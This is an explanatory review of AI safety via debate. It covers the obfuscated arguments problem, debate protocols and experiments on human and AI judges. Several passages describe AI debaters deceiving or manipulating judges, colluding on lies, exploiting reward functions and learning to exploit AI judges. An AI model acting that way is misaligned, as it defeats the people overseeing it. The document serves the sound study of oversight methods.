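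### Whether training to persuade trains deception

A system that earns its reward by convincing people might learn to deceive them. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this training isn't obviously safe. They reply that neither debater has to lie, since each can choose the true answer, and that the obvious remedies make things worse. If developers rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, for example, the debaters could collude on a consistent set of lies. They add that systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning already find ways to exploit their reward functions.

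This reply depends on the central claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, self-play should remove lies, but if some kinds of lies are easier to defend than to refute, the same training will make the system better at telling them. Irving said in 2019 that a debater might also acquire goals of its own, since it is trained to win. He suggested adding tools that let one debater point to what the other is thinking.

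A more extreme worry is that a debater could find words that manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. The authors thought that a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, and that a debater could win by exposing an opponent's attempt. Wei Dai replied that the debater exposing the attempt would have to know about the same human weakness, recognize the attempt, and convince the judge before it worked. Christiano agreed that short statements help but don't fix the problem, and said he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack".

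Short statements also have a drawback. Wei Dai gave the example of debaters writing software. If they can't explain a good design in the space allowed, they may optimize for qualities that are easier to defend, such as speed. Irving said one could equally call this a bias toward answers people can be confident in. He thought it mattered whether the resulting answer was wrong or only less precise.

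### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate seriously with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate.

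Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from weak points. The team therefore made the debaters break their arguments into explicit claims and pick one disputed claim for the next round. The judge would then decide the whole debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

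Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. Whether it spills depends on the total displaced by the ice and the air inside it. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total needn't rise. If it includes the air, it doesn't displace more water. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the point under attack. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.

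These repairs left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a fatal flaw, and neither side knows where the flaw is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but still be unable to show the judge a false step.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. Suppose that the liar says it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the liar picks a number *X* below the square root and makes two claims:

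- No prime factor is smaller than *X*.
- No prime factor lies between *X* and the square root.

One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, yet finding the factor is believed to be extremely hard. The dispute over the trees in North America was different because experts who knew all the facts could always choose the right half.

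Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this case to cause trouble, since a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying. Such an argument supports the false answer with a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way. In a version they worked out in formal logic, two levels produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels would produce 1,024 claims, and someone who checked ten at random would find the false one about 1% of the time.

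This undermines the central claim because telling the lie now takes much less work than refuting it. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who can't point to an error. If judges trust such arguments, dishonest debaters will use them, and if they don't, honest debaters will lose whenever they need a long argument.

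Honest arguments in these debates were often long. The partial examples that Barnes and Christiano published already had more than 20 claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about the final ones. If an argument needs 30 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 74%.

The researchers concluded that the PSPACE theorem had made them too optimistic. If debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and a judge to check with the help of random choices. An expert's well-founded confidence may have no such proof, especially if it comes from experience with many similar problems. The evidence is a set of worked examples, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the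 examples came from people trying to win ordinary debates, which suggests the problem isn't only theoretical.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, so theorists looked for games that an honest debater could win with limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed one in which debater A writes out every step of its work, including its prediction of what a person would say wherever the work calls for human judgment. Debater B points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

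*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of the work, gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A person would normally have to decide whether each study had clear methodological flaws. In the debate, A predicts all those decisions, and a person checks at most the one that B disputes. In general, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent uses far more. This proves the central claim under one strong assumption, that the task breaks down into steps that a person can judge and that A can feasibly write out in full.

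An AI may have learned shortcuts that make the second half of that assumption unrealistic. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so that the full record would have a million steps. A could instead write out its own 1,000 steps and expand only the one that B disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if one of A's steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, B is in the same position as the honest debater in the RSA example.

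One possible remedy is to let B give A a similar problem whose answer B secretly knows. In the RSA case, B could multiply two primes of its own and ask A which range contains a factor. If A can't tell, there is little reason to trust its confidence about the original ranges. This approach works for some problems but not others.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes B's job. A still splits the problem into parts, but B gives a probability that each part is correct, and A has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low. If A's argument has 1,000 parts and one unknown part is false, B can give each a probability of 99.9%, which implies one expected error. A can't exploit these estimates because it can't locate the error either. B's probabilities only have to be good enough that A, with its limited computing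 power, can't distinguish them from the right ones.

The drawback is that honest arguments can fail when they are long and fragile. If a true conclusion needs all 1,000 parts to be correct, B can give the same 99.9% estimates, and A may be unable to show that any of them is too low. The guarantee therefore assumes that a true answer has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Without a stable argument, an honest debater may fail to establish something true. That is probably safer than letting a liar establish something false, but it could exclude many of the questions on which people most need help. The proof also shows only that B has a computationally feasible strategy, and training might not find it.

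In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Irving said of obfuscated arguments that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He had by then cofounded Resolution, an organization that studies the alignment of superintelligent AI. He thought that any method that uses AI to help supervise AI, including amplification, had a good chance of running into the problem once humans could no longer reliably supervise the systems. In his view, experiments with current models can't yet settle the matter, because the models' accuracy decays after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. He still included AI-assisted supervision in the combination of techniques he would bet on.

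## Testing the idea with human experts and lay judges

Christiano thought people could study the explanation standard before any AI system could explain itself, by having human experts play the AI. In one example from the post that Arbital reproduces, an undergraduate has to predict the result of a new experiment in high-energy physics with the "help" of physicists who don't care about her or the truth. She has little time, and the subject requires detailed background knowledge, unfamiliar abstractions and difficult reasoning. She can only control what the physicists are rewarded for, but her control over that is almost complete.

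She succeeds if her predictions are nearly as good as the ones the physicists would make if they cared. Christiano doesn't put a number on "nearly", but a natural measure is the share of the gap between judge and expert that the arguments close:

(*A* − *U*) / (*E* − *U*),

where *U* is the judge's accuracy unaided, *A* is her accuracy after hearing the arguments, and *E* is the experts' accuracy. If these are 50%, 80% and 90%, the arguments close three-quarters of the gap.

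The experiment needs only a few experts, one or more judges who don't know the field, and a hard question. Christiano suggested trying it in sessions of two to eight hours and comparing the judge's answers with the experts' own, or with the truth where it can be established. The experts could compete for play money or for part of their pay, though he thought a good-faith effort to win would matter more than the stakes. He also suggested having the same experts face different judges and then work together on better strategies, since a dishonest expert might otherwise lose only because nobody had yet found a deceptive strategy that works.

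### Debates between current models

Researchers no longer need people to play the AI. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for several experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about science and technology. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored the idea. In the main experiment, each judge chose an answer, read a debate of about 600 words between two copies of the model, and chose again. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

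The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single copy of the model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. The judge's accuracy in this condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant but modest. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, while random guessing would give about 46. By a rough calculation, 53 isn't reliably better than chance, and the final accuracies in debate and consultancy aren't reliably different either.

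Combining judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

This experiment comes closer than most to reproducing the gap Christiano described, since the model's advantage was broader knowledge rather than access to hidden text. But the questions depended on facts, not long chains of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the answers themselves without having specialists check them, so they had no measure of expert accuracy for comparison.

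Developers would probably want AI judges for most training debates, because people are slow and expensive. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

### Judges who already have an opinion

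Christiano's undergraduate has no view about the physics experiment, but real judges often have prior views and may show belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite relevant sources, debated specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

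Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 percentage points. For skeptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. But debate itself helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for skeptics. The advantage differed because consultancy, which uses a single advisor, made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate.

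The consultancy results suggest that deference to the consultant was at least as big a problem as stubbornness. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% ended with the right answer. When they started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% switched to it. When the consultant backed a judge's mistake, only 18.9% of judges corrected it. Belief bias is easier to see in this last group, but those judges also had nobody to tell them they were wrong.

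Judges may also believe from the start that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions of which GPT-4 answered 75% correctly, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model about its answer, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments gave no overall advantage, but improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second experiment, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

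Comparing debate with consultancy has a weakness. Experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to it scores 50%. A judge who always deferred to GPT-4's own answers here would score 75%. Beating a consultant assigned at random therefore doesn't show that debate is better than trusting a model that is usually right.

### Arguments that sound better than they are

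An arguer's style can sway even a judge with no prior opinion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people who hadn't read a detective story judge debates between AI models about who committed the crime in it. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its speeches, using impressive jargon, relying on fallacies or exploiting first impressions. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers couldn't establish an effect for any one style.

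The experiment probably makes debate look more vulnerable than it is. The researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left its opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the manipulation. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. Exposing the manipulation might well have helped, because the 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it less often than other judges (48% against 63%).

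Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large difference may partly reflect which mysteries were harder, rather than speaking order, because there were only four mysteries, and the side accusing the culprit spoke first in every version of two of them and second in every version of the other two.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive or opportunity. Looking for physical evidence seems to have been a better method, and training judges to do so might help, although Liu and colleagues didn't test such training.

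### Hidden text in place of expertise

Most experiments have given the arguers a text or picture that the judge can't see, and few have given them greater skill than the judge. In 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, Irving and colleagues suggested withholding information from the judge, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their one-pixel game, Alice might truthfully say that the center of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also appear at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The team published no win rates.

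Hiding information from the judge makes an experiment easy to score, since the researchers know the answer and the judge can't look it up. But it removes much of the difficulty Christiano had in mind. Anyone can understand a pixel or a sentence from a story once they see it, whereas an undergraduate might still not understand the right equation after a physicist shows it to her.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, came closer to the experiment in the post. They argued that social scientists should help find out whether people are good enough judges, because that is a question about people. They suspected that debate would work for judges above some level of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it. They also described informal debates at OpenAI, in which Christiano took part. Two specialists, one of them lying, argued about theoretical computer science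 before a lay judge.

In one debate, the judge had little chance to speak, misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the confusion. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar described a fast algorithm. The honest debater quoted Wikipedia to show that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, and argued that a step in the algorithm broke this rule. Every judge picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell offered this as an illustration, not as data. The question had no proven answer, so the "honest" side was the one both specialists believed.

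The first larger experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories, and argue for right or wrong answers to questions about them. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the passage. They did best with short excerpts the writers had selected, and adding the writers' arguments didn't help.

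One possible reason was that the writers hadn't answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes. When the scoring only mildly encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, they were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% with excerpts, arguments and rebuttals. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the debate helped.

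In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed judges only the parts of the story that debaters quoted and let them decide when to stop. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story could reach about 92.5%. If an unaided judge would score 50%, debate closed 80% of the gap between the two.

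These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent adds anything to a single consultant and had no condition with excerpts alone. Their consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than their debaters did, so debate's advantage didn't come simply from more evidence. It may have come from letting the opponent choose some of the evidence.

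Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and 21 trained people as judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% without help. People who can read the story score at least 89% on such questions, so debate closed between 70% and 97% of the gap between them and judges without help, depending on the readers' exact accuracy. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript.

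Khan and colleagues also made the arguers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were. This is some of the best evidence for the central claim of the 2018 proposal, though the judges in this part were AI models. The debaters could also show quotations that a program had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warned that without these quotations, a liar could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

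Much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, even if they never reply to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play with a model as the judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one advisor, 62.0% with separate arguments for both answers, and 65.7% with a debate.

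When no text is hidden from the judge, the arguers need some other advantage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge was also a model and could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

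The experiments with human judges met Christiano's conditions to different degrees:

| Experiment | What the arguers had that the judge lacked | Limit on the judge | What made the arguers try to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and Askell | Training in computer science | 15 to 20 minutes | Agreement to play a side |
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | Time to read the passage | 90 seconds, later 5 minutes | A bonus when a judge chose their answer |
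| Michael and colleagues | The story | A small penalty for each extra round | A leaderboard |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 900 words | Instructions, and selection of the most persuasive arguments |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources | Three rounds | Instructions |
| Carro and colleagues | Broader knowledge | About 600 words | Instructions |
| Liu and colleagues | The story | Six speeches | Instructions |

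Only the informal trials of 2019 put specialists in a difficult subject before a lay judge, and those trials offered no real reward for winning. None of these experiments trained an AI system to persuade human judges, which is the situation the post is about. Developers have trained AI debaters using AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which such training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

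### Whether human experts can stand in for AI

Christiano gave several reasons why success with human experts might not carry over to AI. One was that a very capable AI could still be unable to explain itself, which a test with people can't detect. This was an obstacle in 2023, when Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used and that its debates were no more useful to judges than its consultancies (78% against 80%). Models have since become good enough at arguing for people to learn from their debates. But experimenters usually tell each model which answer to defend, so its argument needn't reflect how it would reach an answer itself. A model that can write a helpful case for an assigned answer may still be unable to explain its own recommendations.

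The gap in ability between an AI and its user may also be larger than the gap between an expert and a layperson, and the AI may think in much less familiar ways. Christiano considered these "alien minds" the bigger issue. He was less concerned about the ability gap because an expert with plenty of time is already quite a bit more capable than a layperson in a hurry. He thought that by the time AI systems were that far ahead of their users, human contributions to AI control would probably no longer be relevant.

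This reasoning is about how long people will remain useful, and doesn't show that the ability gap is harmless in the meantime. An AI can be far ahead of people in one subject while people still decide how to train it. Liu and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few people could judge a debate about work like that, but people may still need to oversee the system that produced it.

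Evidence also suggests that ability matters by itself. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. The obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 debates came from human debaters, whose thinking was familiar.

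So far there is more evidence of trouble from the gap in ability between arguer and judge, but alien thinking could still turn out to be worse. A judge might bridge a large gap in ability by taking more small steps, whereas an idea with no human counterpart may have no explanation she can follow. The experiments can't settle which problem is worse, because every arguer has been either a person or a model that writes much like one.

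Christiano also feared that human experts might "play nice" or lie badly, which would make honesty look stronger than it is. Irving and Askell shared this worry because most specialists have little practice at building a consistent lie. Liars may also give themselves away by taking longer to answer, so Michael and colleagues showed the judge the latest speeches only after both debaters had finished.

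In their experiment, however, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues thought this might be partly because developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest. Carro and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2026. They required each debater to stick to a consistent line because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. A system trained to win might not have this tendency, so debates between ordinary models probably make lies look easier to defeat than they would be against such a system.
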